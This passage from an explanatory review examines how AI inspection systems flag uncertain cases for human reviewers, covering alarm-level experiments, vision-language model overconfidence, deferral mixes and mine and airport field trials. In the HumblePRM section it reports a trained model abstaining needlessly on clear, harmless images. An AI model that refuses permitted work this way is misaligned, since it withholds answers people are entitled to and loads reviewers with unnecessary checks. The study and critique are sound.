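The two ALARM tests have the highest yields, but ALARM would find many errors even with a mediocre uncertainty score, because its models are wrong far more often than the other classifiers and it sends only the most doubtful 5% of cases. A fair comparison of scores would run several signals on the same cases at the same review rate. Zhang and colleagues did this with four other uncertainty methods on the home videos, and the best of them reached 83.5%, less than a percentage point below ALARM.

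### When nearly all the defects are artificial

Factories with few defects can't assemble test sets like these. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues, who are developing the inspection line for electric shavers, had so few faulty prints that they used an image generator to make more images of them. For each of three defect types, they trained classifiers on 50, 100 or 500 images, of which only 10 to 15 were real. The test set contained 24 real defects.

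The network that estimates its uncertainty from random changes to its weights classified 16 of the 24 defects correctly when trained on 50 images per type, and 20 when trained on 500. Its errors halved, but its measured uncertainty from lack of knowledge fell by 96%, from 0.040 to 0.0016. A cutoff chosen for the first version could therefore have sent almost no cases to a reviewer when applied to the second. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 24 percentage points in both versions.

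Twenty-four images are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The generator produces variations on defects that the factory has already photographed, so the network can become more certain without learning anything about other defects. The team hasn't published a deferral threshold or a review rate for the line.

### Do vision-language models show doubt?

In Ferdous's tests, small vision-language models could not state their confidence reliably, but the probabilities behind their answers were often useful. Larger models don't necessarily produce useful probabilities. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms doing jobs such as putting a can in a basket. Half of the attempts had failed. The models had to say whether each attempt succeeded, and the researchers calculated the uncertainty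 from the probabilities of the two answers.

The published results imply that GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 28% of the videos and Gemini on about 34%. Gemini classified almost half of the failed attempts as successes, which would be missed defects in an inspection system. In some of these videos, the arm had picked up the wrong can. Yet GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 0.99, and Gemini's was at least 0.9999.

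With an average that high, a 0.90 threshold would have sent reviewers at most about two in every thousand of Gemini's answers. Its average entropy of about 0.0001 was below even the strict 0.001 cutoff of the mine system, MonitorVLM-v2. A factory could instead send reviewers the least certain 5% of answers, whatever their absolute values, but uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the size of the error, with coefficients from −0.02 to 0.31 across the two models and four jobs.

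Asking a model again may not reveal its mistake. *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on computer-generated photographs of rooftop solar work and vehicle repairs. The models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning, and the misreading persisted in seven of the nine models that were asked the question differently. A model that misreads an image the same way each time looks certain by any measure based on how much its answers vary.

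Training can make models abstain more often. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained two small models to describe an image and then judge whether it contained enough evidence for an answer. A separate scoring model graded each step independently, so it could penalise the unsupported judgement that some unlabelled capsules were vitamins, even when the description of them was correct. A score based only on the final answer can't distinguish that mistake from a failure to see the capsules properly.

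The test used 931 pairs of ambiguous images and questions. It counted a response as correct only if the model declined to answer because the image was unclear. The share of correct responses rose from 48.7% to 61.6% for Qwen 3.5 2B and from 59.0% to 63.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. Grading only the final answer left Qwen's share almost unchanged and lowered Gemma's to 55.4%.

Needless abstentions also increased. In a second analysis with different grading rules, Qwen's abstention rate rose from 22% to 91% on ambiguous images and from 0.3% to 4.8% on clear, harmless ones. The second increase would matter on a production line, where most images are clear. If 100 of 10,000 images were ambiguous and these rates held, Qwen would send about 91 ambiguous images and 480 clear ones to reviewers, so about five out of six reviews would be unnecessary.

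These scores also depend heavily on the grading rules, since the same trained model scored both 61.6% and 91%. Reddy and colleagues ran each evaluation once and did not have people check the labels. GPT-5.4 both helped choose the ambiguous images and graded the responses. The questions are about whether it is safe to give advice, so the results may not apply to detecting scratches and cracks.

### Reviewers, new defects and busy hours

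The counts of caught errors above assume that the reviewer gives the right answer, but flagged cases may be the ones that people find hard. ALARM's collection includes 91 videos that people also struggled to classify, yet its theory assumes that reviewers have the same error rate on every case. The software had been wrong on about 42 of the 60 videos it deferred. Reviewers who were right on 95% of those 60 would leave 3 errors, about 39 fewer than the software. If they were right on only 70%, they would leave 18, about 24 fewer. Tests on stored images with known answers can't show which accuracy rate is more realistic.

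The defects in these tests also belong to types the developers already knew about. A stricter test would leave one type out of the training data and count how many examples of it the software flags. None of the defect studies here did this, although *RobustDefect-LLM* has six types to choose from. Even this stricter test would cover only defects that somebody has already photographed, and a factory also needs to know what happens when a worn tool leaves a mark nobody has seen before.

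An average review rate also doesn't show how the workload changes over time. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* reports a simulation of a person labelling images with help from a model that was retrained after every 50 images. Corrections fell from about 30 per batch to between 10 and 15. This suggests that the work gets lighter, but the figures count only corrections, and the person would still have to check the other labels.

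The workload can also jump when lighting changes. Judging by the figures from the first round of that steel test, the software flagged about 17% of normally lit images and 82% of those with unusual lighting. In a shuffled test set, these rates average out to 24%. On a line that inspects 100 sheets an hour, a failing lamp could raise reviews from about 17 an hour to 82.

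## Experiments with the people who receive the flags

Researchers who test on stored data assume that a reviewer gives the same answer whatever the software displays and whichever cases it sends. Experiments with people show that both the display and the selection of cases can change the answer. The most direct evidence on a middle level such as "uncertain" comes from research on alarms in control rooms and cockpits. Psychologists have compared ordinary two-level alarms with likelihood alarms, which have more than two levels, such as silent, "warning" and "alarm", to show how probable a fault is.

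### How a middle level splits the alerts

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked about six containers a minute and judged whether the molecular weight of the contents was too high. The students could click "repair" or let the container pass, but they couldn't examine it themselves. They also had to solve subtraction problems at the same time to order fresh chemicals. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty.

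The simulated alarm follows signal detection theory and gives each container a score. The scores of sound containers form a bell curve centred on 0, and those of faulty containers form a similar curve centred 1.7 standard deviations higher. This distance, d′, is the system's sensitivity. Because the curves overlap, no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A threshold of about −0.1 catches 29 of the 30 faulty containers but also flags 39 of the 70 sound ones.

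A three-level alarm keeps that threshold and adds another at about 1.8. Scores between the two trigger a "warning", and higher scores trigger an "alarm". A four-level alarm splits the warnings into yellow and amber.

| Output | Alerts per 100 containers | Real faults | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels: alarm | 68 | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| Three levels: warning | 52 | 15 | 37 | 29% |
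| Three levels: alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Four levels: yellow warning | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Four levels: amber warning | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Four levels: alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |

The split sorts the same 68 alerts into more and less reliable groups, without finding extra faults or removing false alerts. In the three-level version, an alarm is nearly always real, but only 29% of warnings are. Since 30% of all containers are faulty, a warning means little more than "don't know". Half of the 30 faults trigger warnings and one triggers no alert, so a person who ignores warnings misses 16 faults.

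These percentages also depend on how common faults are. If only 1% of containers were faulty, about 14% of alarms and about 1% of warnings would be real at the same thresholds. Psychologists use high fault rates because a short session would otherwise contain almost no faults. Participants in these experiments have therefore seen alarms that are far more reliable than those a typical inspector would see.

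### The cry wolf effect

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they prefer false alarms to misses. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, most alarms in safety-related work are therefore false, and people who repeatedly get false alarms may trust the system less, respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the cry wolf effect. In the chemical plant, students with the two-level alarm acted on only 38 of its 68 alarms. Since they couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, they probably ignored about 13 real faults.

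Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment, though. A miss and an unnecessary repair each lost a student two points, and a student who acted on all 68 alarms would make 40 errors, compared with 30 for one who ignored them all. At the factory's prices given earlier, $1,000 for a miss and $20 for a false alarm, acting on every alarm would cost $1,780 and ignoring them all would cost $30,000. The experiment shows that people respond less to unreliable alarms, but its response rates may not apply to work where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

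Other evidence on the cry wolf effect is mixed. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

False alarms can also make people doubt the system when it reports no problem. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) gave 72 students one second to look for the digit 3 in a blurred picture of nine digits. A cueing system advised "target" or "no target". The students could look again for three seconds if they gave up 2 points. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The experiment presented the task to half of the students as screening for cancer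 and to the other half as sorting two kinds of tissue.

When the system was prone to false alarms, the "cancer" group often rechecked after both "target" and "no target" cues, while the "tissue" group seldom did. Students also rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both were right 80% of the time. A system prone to false alarms may therefore create extra work on the cases it doesn't flag, at least when people think a miss would be serious.

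### More levels or a higher threshold

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) ran an early test of likelihood alarms. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition, and a simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention and don't necessarily add to their mental load. But the study had only four participants, and the likelihood information improved their judgments only when the tracking was hard.

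The Berlin experiments are larger. Wiczorek and colleagues built on an earlier study by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which 60 people worked in the same simulated plant with two or three alarm levels. When they couldn't check the containers, people with two levels acted on about 70% of alarms, while those with three levels acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings. The three-level groups made fewer wrong decisions and completed more chemical orders.

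The study with 44 students added a four-level alarm. Students with three levels acted on all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. Those with four levels acted on all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Wrong decisions fell with each added level, mainly because students made fewer unnecessary repairs. The study found no clear difference in misses, and the number of correct chemical orders hardly changed.

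*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared the same three systems with another two-level alarm, whose threshold lay between the yellow and amber warnings. This stricter alarm sounded for about 34 of every 100 containers and was correct about 69% of the time, but it stayed silent for about 7 of the 30 faults. Participants acted on its alarms and passed the containers it did not flag. They missed fewer faults with this alarm than with any of the other systems, although the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did.

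Average responses give a rough idea of the errors per 100 containers:

| System | Missed faults | Unnecessary repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, low threshold | about 14 | about 22 |
| Three levels | about 13 | about 11 |
| Four levels | about 10 | about 9 |
| Two levels, higher threshold | about 7 | about 11 |

With four levels, 10 of 14 participants ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half acted on nearly all the amber ones. Many people in effect treated the four levels as two. Zirk and colleagues therefore suggest that a higher threshold may work better than extra levels when people can't check an alarm.

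However, the higher threshold did better only because people ignored so many alerts from the other systems. At the factory's prices, its errors would cost about $7,200 per 100 containers, compared with $1,780 for the low threshold if people acted on every alarm. If a miss is very costly, training or requiring people to respond could help more than raising the threshold.

The two studies probably share most of their participants. The task and alarm settings match, and adding a group of 15 to the 44 students gives the 59 people whom Zirk and colleagues analysed. The second paper also weakens one result of the first. It used d′ for the person and machine together and a different statistical test, and found no clear advantage of three levels over the low-threshold alarm.

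*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. People made a higher share of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, and did equally well with four and five. The researchers suggest that four is the best number.

That number may be particular to this task. With equal penalties, an alert is worth acting on only if it is more likely than not to be real. In the plant described above, a person who acted on every alarm and ignored every warning would make 18 errors per 100 containers with either three or four levels. The fourth level helped because people don't follow this rule. They tend to respond to roughly the share of alerts they expect to be real, a habit called probability matching. This works badly for 52 warnings when only 29% are real, but splitting them gives people a group they feel safe ignoring.

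### Why some experiments found no benefit

The largest reported benefit comes from a nuclear-plant simulation with 60 university students, none of them plant operators. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), the students controlled water flow and temperature while watching for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured tube. Each fault had either a two-level or a three-level alarm. A student who acknowledged an alert could then see the plant's indicators and diagnose the fault.

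For the steam-line fault, students scored 0.92 with a three-level alarm and 0.47 with a two-level one at deciding which alerts to acknowledge, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The gap mostly reflects how much information each alarm gave. Exactly half of the two-level alarms were real, so students had no basis for deciding which to acknowledge. In the three-level version, 90% of alarms and 10% of warnings were real, so anyone who acknowledged every alarm and ignored every warning would score about 0.94.

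The advantage of three-level alarms was much smaller once students could use the indicators. Their diagnosis score for the steam-line fault was 0.97 with three levels and 0.92 with two. For the tube fault, whose indicators could be misleading, it was 0.76 with three levels and 0.66 with two. Students with three levels also tended not to respond to warnings, even though one in ten was real. When one fault had a three-level alarm and the other had a two-level alarm, students sometimes did no better than chance at recognising alerts for the tube fault.

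Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no such benefit. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. Each pilot used both a two-level and a three-level alert. The two-level alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms in one experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the other.

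The third level didn't make the pilots more accurate overall in either experiment. In the experiment with equal errors, it made their tracking about 7% worse. In the other, it reduced accuracy when tracking was difficult. Spoken alerts fared better than coloured ones, which slowed the pilots' responses when there was a third level and tracking was difficult.

The share of real alerts at each level suggests why these results differ from the others:

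| Experiment | Two-level alarm | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 43% | 29% | 88% |
| Nuclear simulator | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Cockpit, equal errors | 78% | 48% | 81% |
| Cockpit, more false alarms | 72% | 50% | 71% |

In the chemical plant and the nuclear simulator, adding a middle level made the top level far more reliable than the two-level alarm. In the cockpit it barely changed the top level's reliability, so pilots had to learn an extra signal for little gain. The cockpit's middle level covered aircraft passing at three or four miles, which were the hardest cases for the pilots too, since three miles counted as a conflict and four didn't.

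The pilots could also see the traffic, whereas the Berlin students without a checking option had only the alarm. A pilot who can judge the distance on the display has less use for a "maybe". With only 12 people per group, the experiments could also have missed a modest benefit. But Colcombe's dissertation, which may include some of the same data, reports four experiments with a similar display in which three-level alerts also didn't make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

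Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots were much better at spotting conflicts with the lower threshold (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89), the opposite of what Zirk and colleagues found. The cockpit alarm was still right about 72% of the time at its lower threshold, and pilots could check it against the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the size of the improvement, which they measured by comparing two different groups of pilots.

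### When people can check an alert

A factory reviewer can look at the part, so the most relevant alarm experiments are those that let people check. In half of the groups in Wiczorek and Manzey's earlier study, participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Those with a two-level alarm system checked 92% of alarms and acted on only 1% without checking. Those with a three-level system checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and for nearly all the other alarms they repaired the container without checking.

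The group with two levels made about 63 checks per 100 containers and the group with three made about 54, so the middle level saved about one check in seven. Both groups made far fewer wrong decisions than people who couldn't check, and when people could check, the number of levels no longer affected accuracy. The three-level group also completed more chemical orders.

This benefit may disappear when checking takes more effort. In two further studies, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*) increased the effort of each check and found no advantage of likelihood alarms over two-level ones. Real inspection is also less certain than the picture in the experiment, because a reviewer can look straight at a hairline crack and miss it.

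A middle level therefore seems most useful for telling people which cases they can settle quickly. In the checking experiment, people saved effort on the confident alarms, which they acted on without checking. They checked the warnings about as much as they had checked the old alarms.

### Whether the deferred set changes the reviewer

In a deferral system, the software also determines the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured how deferral methods change this mix, and then gave people different mixes of cases to judge.

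The experiments tested three methods for deciding which cases to defer to a person. One defers the cases where the classifier's top prediction has the lowest probability, one compares the classifier's confidence with a model of human error, and one learns classification and deferral together. In the chest X-ray data, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

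Even so, if collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in training, they would make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred images. A rare class can be deferred at a much higher rate than other cases and still be a small share of what the reviewer sees.

The mixture changed more when Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class of galaxy from the training data. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the one that models human error. The same thing happened with a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, where the share reached about 90% with all three methods. A factory might see this if it trained its software on very few defects and then received a bad batch. If defects were rare in both training and production, the reviewer would more likely see mostly sound parts.

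For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who hadn't left the browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, for a total of 33,900 judgments. The instructions explained that an AI model had passed these images to a human. One group saw equal numbers of each class, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right.

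All the groups drew on the same two pools of 135 images, so a harder set of images can't explain the differences. The figures below for non-smooth galaxies are estimates based on the group averages and the paper's statistical comparisons.

| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | about 86% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% |
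| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% |

People did worst on whichever class they saw most. In the two groups where one class made up 90% of the images, this lowered total accuracy to 65% and 66%, compared with 75% in the balanced group. When both classes count equally, accuracy was about 74% in the balanced group and 75% and 72% in the others. The groups could tell the galaxies apart about equally well, but they differed in how readily they gave each answer.

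The two groups that saw mostly one type of galaxy moved their answers closer to an even split. The group that saw 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" about 57% of the time. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, the figure would have been about 67%. The group that saw 90% non-smooth galaxies answered "non-smooth" about 61% of the time instead of 73%.

### Why rare cases can push people either way

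This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied since 2005. When people search images for something that appears in no more than about 10% of them, they miss it more often than when it is common, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. Pesenti and colleagues cite evidence of this in laboratory tests, in newly trained airport screeners and in breast-cancer screening. In the galaxy experiment, the prevalence effect would have reduced accuracy on the rarer class.

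Pesenti and colleagues think their participants showed the test-taker's effect instead. A student who has answered B five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt the next B, even though the earlier answers are irrelevant. Someone who expects a balanced set of galaxies might likewise switch to "non-smooth" after a long run of smooth ones.

To test this, the researchers looked at the times people switched from one answer to the other. In the unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced group, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers.

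But this pattern would appear even if people ignored their earlier answers. When 90% of galaxies are smooth, most long runs are of "smooth" answers, so a change after a long run is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. If each answer were independent and people had the accuracies in the table, a change would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% of the time after five identical ones. The movement towards an even split is better evidence for the test-taker's effect than the runs are.

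Contrast could produce the same shift. After dozens of smooth galaxies, a faint irregularity in the next one may stand out more and make it look non-smooth. The study didn't test this explanation. Accuracy stayed steady across the 150 images, so neither practice nor tiredness explains the result.

The task may also explain why the prevalence effect didn't appear. A baggage screener searches a cluttered image for a small object and can stop too early, but a galaxy fills the centre of its picture, so the participants didn't have to search for it. They were also told that the images were difficult for a machine, which may have led them to expect a mixture. Without feedback, they had little chance to correct that expectation.

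A factory's costs depend heavily on which effect dominates. Suppose a deferred set contains 450 sound parts and 50 defective ones, and the reviewer behaves like the galaxy participants, with "non-smooth" standing for "defective". The reviewer would miss 11 defective parts and wrongly reject 126 sound ones at the balanced group's accuracy, but miss 7 and wrongly reject 171 at the unbalanced group's. At the factory's prices, this change would save $4,000 in misses and add $900 in false alarms. The prevalence effect would instead increase the misses.

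Galaxy judgments can't show which of these would happen with scratches or cracks. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. That might counter the test-taker's effect, but it could also lead reviewers to expect sound parts and stop looking sooner. A factory would learn more by testing the message on parts whose condition it already knows.

### Showing the machine's guess

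A system can send a case to a reviewer with or without its best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both options with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Participants judged whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The software had deferred all 80, but the participants didn't know that. For 20 photographs they saw only a message that the software had deferred, for 20 only its guess, for 20 both and for 20 neither.

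People were more accurate when the message said the system had deferred but didn't show its guess. Showing the guess could make them less accurate, especially when it was wrong. This is anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays too close to the first answer they see. The deferral message alone may prompt people to look more closely, although the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the software's guess was wrong half the time. In the factory example, it would be right for 424 of the 500 deferred parts, so showing it might raise the reviewer's overall accuracy. But 16 of the wrong guesses label a defective part "sound", and anchoring on those would make the reviewer more likely to miss the defects that the review is meant to catch. A factory could ask for the reviewer's verdict before showing the guess.

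These effects are also missing from calculations that combine software with past human decisions, as in the ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues. Doctors who received only the deferred scans, with a message attached, might have judged them differently.

Receiving deferred cases can also benefit people. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated work to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Pesenti and colleagues add that people who worked on the deferred cases felt more capable than those who worked on randomly chosen cases.

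The software may have given people cases that suited them better, which would make them more accurate without changing how they worked. Bondi and colleagues compared different messages on the same collection of photographs, so their result is better evidence that communication itself matters.

### What trained screeners do with an aid

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students. Each person looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an aid that could announce a target or draw a red frame around it, and they could switch these cues on or off at any time.

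The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners' d′ barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.33. The evidence that it helped students more than screeners is only suggestive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Each group had only 15 people after the researchers excluded one student.

With the aid, the screeners were readier to report a weapon, although their d′ barely changed. Their average scores imply that they flagged about 84% of the bags with weapons, up from 76% without the aid, and about 9% of the harmless bags, up from 6%. But they marked the weapon's correct position in 78% of cases with the aid and 74% without it, so some of the extra flags were on bags that contained a weapon but were flagged for the wrong reason. The aid sometimes framed a harmless object in such a bag.

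Chavaillaz and colleagues also measured trust by how often people agreed with the aid. Screeners agreed with 76% of its "target" messages and 96% of its "no target" messages, while students agreed with 58% and 88%. The researchers suggest that screeners were better at judging how reliable the aid was, but both groups rated their trust in it about equally.

Agreement with an aid is a poor measure of trust when people can see the evidence for themselves. Without an aid, screeners correctly cleared about 94% of harmless bags and students cleared 89%. With the aid, screeners agreed with 96% of "no target" messages and students with 88%, so both groups could have reached nearly the same agreement without looking at it.

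The aid's "no target" messages were always right, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a screener would catch a knife in a bag the aid had wrongly cleared.

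## Measurements in mines, factories and security checkpoints

In the airport experiment, the researchers knew which bags contained weapons. Staff at a working checkpoint or factory have no such list and learn of a miss only when somebody else finds the item. Most field studies therefore compare two imperfect inspectors, usually the software and the people already doing the job, and don't count items that both miss.

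### Four months in an underground mine

Wu and colleagues ran their mine system, MonitorVLM-v2, for four months on ten fixed cameras. Two trained inspectors watched the same feeds as part of the site's normal routine. Together, the system and the inspectors found 96 confirmed violations:

| Found by | Violations |
|---|---|
| The system only | 64 |
| Both | 25 |
| The inspectors only | 7 |

The system found 89 violations and the inspectors found 32, a ratio of 2.78. But the system ran 24 hours a day and the inspectors covered only 18, so the ratio per hour of coverage is about 2.1.

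That lower figure assumes that violations are as common at night as during the day, but Wu and colleagues don't report when the violations happened. If there were none during the unwatched hours, the ratio would still be 2.78. If there were twice as many per hour as in the rest of the day, it would be about 1.7. Finding violations at night benefits the mine, but hiring another inspector could also have provided some of that benefit.

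The system's miss rate is uncertain because nobody independently counted the violations. The best evidence is that it found 25 of the 32 violations that the inspectors found (78%), so it probably misses about one in five of the violations that people notice. With so few cases, the true share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 89%.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the two sides miss violations independently of each other, then

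missed by both ≈ (found only by the system × found only by the inspectors) / found by both

The estimate should use only the 18 hours that both covered. If violations were spread evenly over the day, the system would have found about 67 in those hours, including 42 that only it found. The formula gives 42 × 7 / 25, or about 12 violations that nobody recorded. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the system and the human monitors miss violations independently, which is unlikely. Wu and colleagues trace the system's errors to poor light, glare, distance and obstructed views, which also make it hard for a person to see a violation on a screen.

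### The missing count of false alarms

The study gives much less information about workload. Operators had to confirm every violation before the system recorded it, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many alerts the operators reviewed or how long the reviews took. The reported 19-fold increase in speed is in the software's processing time, which is now 0.15 to 0.39 seconds per three-second window, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 seconds when the model wrote out its reasoning.

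The study reports "seven incorrect identifications" during the trial. These are probably the seven violations that only the inspectors caught, not false alarms, since 89 correct and 7 incorrect identifications add up to the 96 confirmed violations. If so, the study has no count of false alarms.

The test on stored video suggests that there could have been many false alarms. The system reported a violation in 75 of the 130 harmless events (58%). Its precision was still 88%, because 732 of the 862 test events were real violations. In the mine, real violations occurred less than once a day.

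Ten cameras produce 288,000 three-second windows a day. If 1% of these windows showed a person and the system wrongly flagged 58% of that 1%, operators would get about 1,670 false alerts a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would get about 29 a day, compared with less than one real violation. The harmless events in the test may have been unusually confusing, and the extra training before the trial made the system more accurate overall, so 58% is probably too high for ordinary footage. But another mine couldn't estimate how many operators it would need without knowing the actual false-alarm rate.

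### One candidate or three

Wu and colleagues tested the "uncertain" output only on the 862 stored events. They report that the low-entropy path, which shows the operator one candidate rule, resolved 602 events correctly. The high-entropy path, which shows three, recovered another 247, leaving 13 errors.

However, 602 is also the number of correct predictions in the entire test (547 for violations and 55 for harmless events). If all of them came from the low-entropy path, the system was never right when it was uncertain, which is hard to believe with such a strict entropy cutoff. More likely, the first candidate was right for 602 events across both paths, and the right answer was among the first three for a total of 849.

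On that reading, the correct answer was on a list of three for 98.5% of events. This is useful because choosing from a short list is easier than searching through 35 rules. But the figure doesn't show how many events were uncertain enough for the operator to see the list, and it rests on the assumption that the operator always picks the right answer from the three.

The field trial can't isolate the effect of the "uncertain" output either, because it had no version of the system without the entropy rule. The 89 violations are therefore evidence for the whole combination of cameras, software and operators. The mine could have measured the effect of the "uncertain" output by switching the system to single-candidate output every other week and comparing the operators' errors and time.

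### Inspectors and software at an airport

Some systems have no "uncertain" output, but a disagreement between the software and a person can serve the same purpose. For *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 33,819 X-ray images of baggage from airport checkpoints, along with the decisions of more than 100 inspectors. They ran prohibited-item detection software on the same images, and a screening expert then judged which decisions were right.

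| Inspector | Software | Prohibited item | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | 7,448 | 479 |
| Rejected | Cleared | 339 | 745 |
| Cleared | Rejected | 840 | 4,473 |
| Cleared | Cleared | 0 | 19,495 |

Of the 8,627 images with prohibited items, the inspectors missed 840 (9.7%) and the software missed 339 (3.9%). But the software wrongly rejected 4,952 harmless bags, about one in five, compared with 1,224, about one in twenty, for the inspectors.

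The table's zero for prohibited items missed by both the inspectors and the software is suspicious, because Huang and colleagues count as harmless all 19,495 images that both cleared, and don't report checking them separately. If the inspectors and the software missed items independently, the formula from the mine gives 840 × 339 / 7,448, or about 38 items that both missed. A careful second look at a random sample of the 19,495 images would test this estimate, but the sample would have to be large, because only about one image in 500 would contain a missed item.

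A checkpoint that relied on the software could halve its total misses and still let more knives through. Power banks account for 82% of the inspectors' rejections, while rare items, including knives, tools and mercury, account for only 1.6%, or 144 images. The software's rejections all fall into five common categories, including power banks, cosmetics and lighters. The 840 items that only the software caught were therefore probably common ones, while the 339 that only the inspectors caught may include many of the rare ones.

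### Combining the two sets of decisions

Huang and colleagues recombined the recorded decisions to calculate what would have happened under two policies, without running a live trial. Under one policy, people review only the items the software clears, and under the other, only the items it rejects. The software's decision on the remaining items is final.

The table compares these with two policies in which an inspector sees every image and a second reviewer who never makes a mistake checks some of the decisions. The misses exclude items that both the inspector and the software cleared.

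| Policy | Images people examine | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 33,819 | 840 | 1,224 |
| Software alone | 0 | 339 | 4,952 |
| People review the software's clearances | 20,579 | 0 | 5,697 |
| People review the software's rejections | 13,240 | 1,179 | 479 |
| Second reviewer settles every disagreement | 33,819 + 6,397 | 0 | 479 |
| Second reviewer checks only bags the inspector cleared and the software rejected | 33,819 + 5,313 | 0 | 1,224 |

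Huang and colleagues report 339 misses, or 3.9%, rather than 1,179, when people review only the software's rejections. Their figure assumes that inspectors would catch the 840 prohibited items that the software rejected, but the records show that inspectors had cleared those images. Counting these items as missed raises the miss rate to 13.7%, which is worse than the 9.7% for inspectors alone. Huang and colleagues recommend reviewing only the rejections for parcels and at busy railway stations. In their data, this policy cuts the number of images that people examine by 61% but lets through 339 more prohibited items than inspectors alone.

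Having inspectors review the software's clearances instead catches every item that either the inspectors or the software noticed, but it rejects 14,324 bags, compared with 9,011 for inspectors alone. If somebody has to open each rejected bag, people would examine 39% fewer images but open 59% more bags.

The published time savings are also too high. Huang and colleagues report that inspectors alone take 21.2 seconds per image, compared with 8.1 when people review the clearances and 6.0 when they review the rejections. They divide the total time by the number of decisions, which counts every reviewed image twice. Dividing by the number of bags gives 13.0 and 8.4 seconds, which lowers the savings from 62% and 72% to 39% and 60%. The corrected figures still don't account separately for the time spent opening the extra bags.

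### Reviewing only the disagreements

The inspectors and the software disagreed on 6,397 of the 33,819 images, or 19%. Reviewing these disagreements would improve safety at this checkpoint, but it would add 19% to the inspectors' work. Inspectors would still have to examine every image, because a disagreement cannot be detected until an inspector has looked at the image.

Most of the safety benefit comes from reviewing the 5,313 bags that the inspector cleared and the software rejected. About one in six of these contained a prohibited item. In the other 1,084 disagreements, the inspector rejected the bag and the software cleared it. Reviewing those bags could remove 745 false alarms, but a second reviewer could also release 339 prohibited items that the inspector had caught. A checkpoint whose main goal is to avoid misses should therefore let those rejections stand without review.

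Assuming a perfect second reviewer is especially optimistic here, because a trained inspector has already examined and cleared each of the 840 missed items. If a second inspector missed half of them, 420 would still get through. The result might depend on whether the software marks the suspicious area or only asks for another look, and the recorded decisions can't show this.
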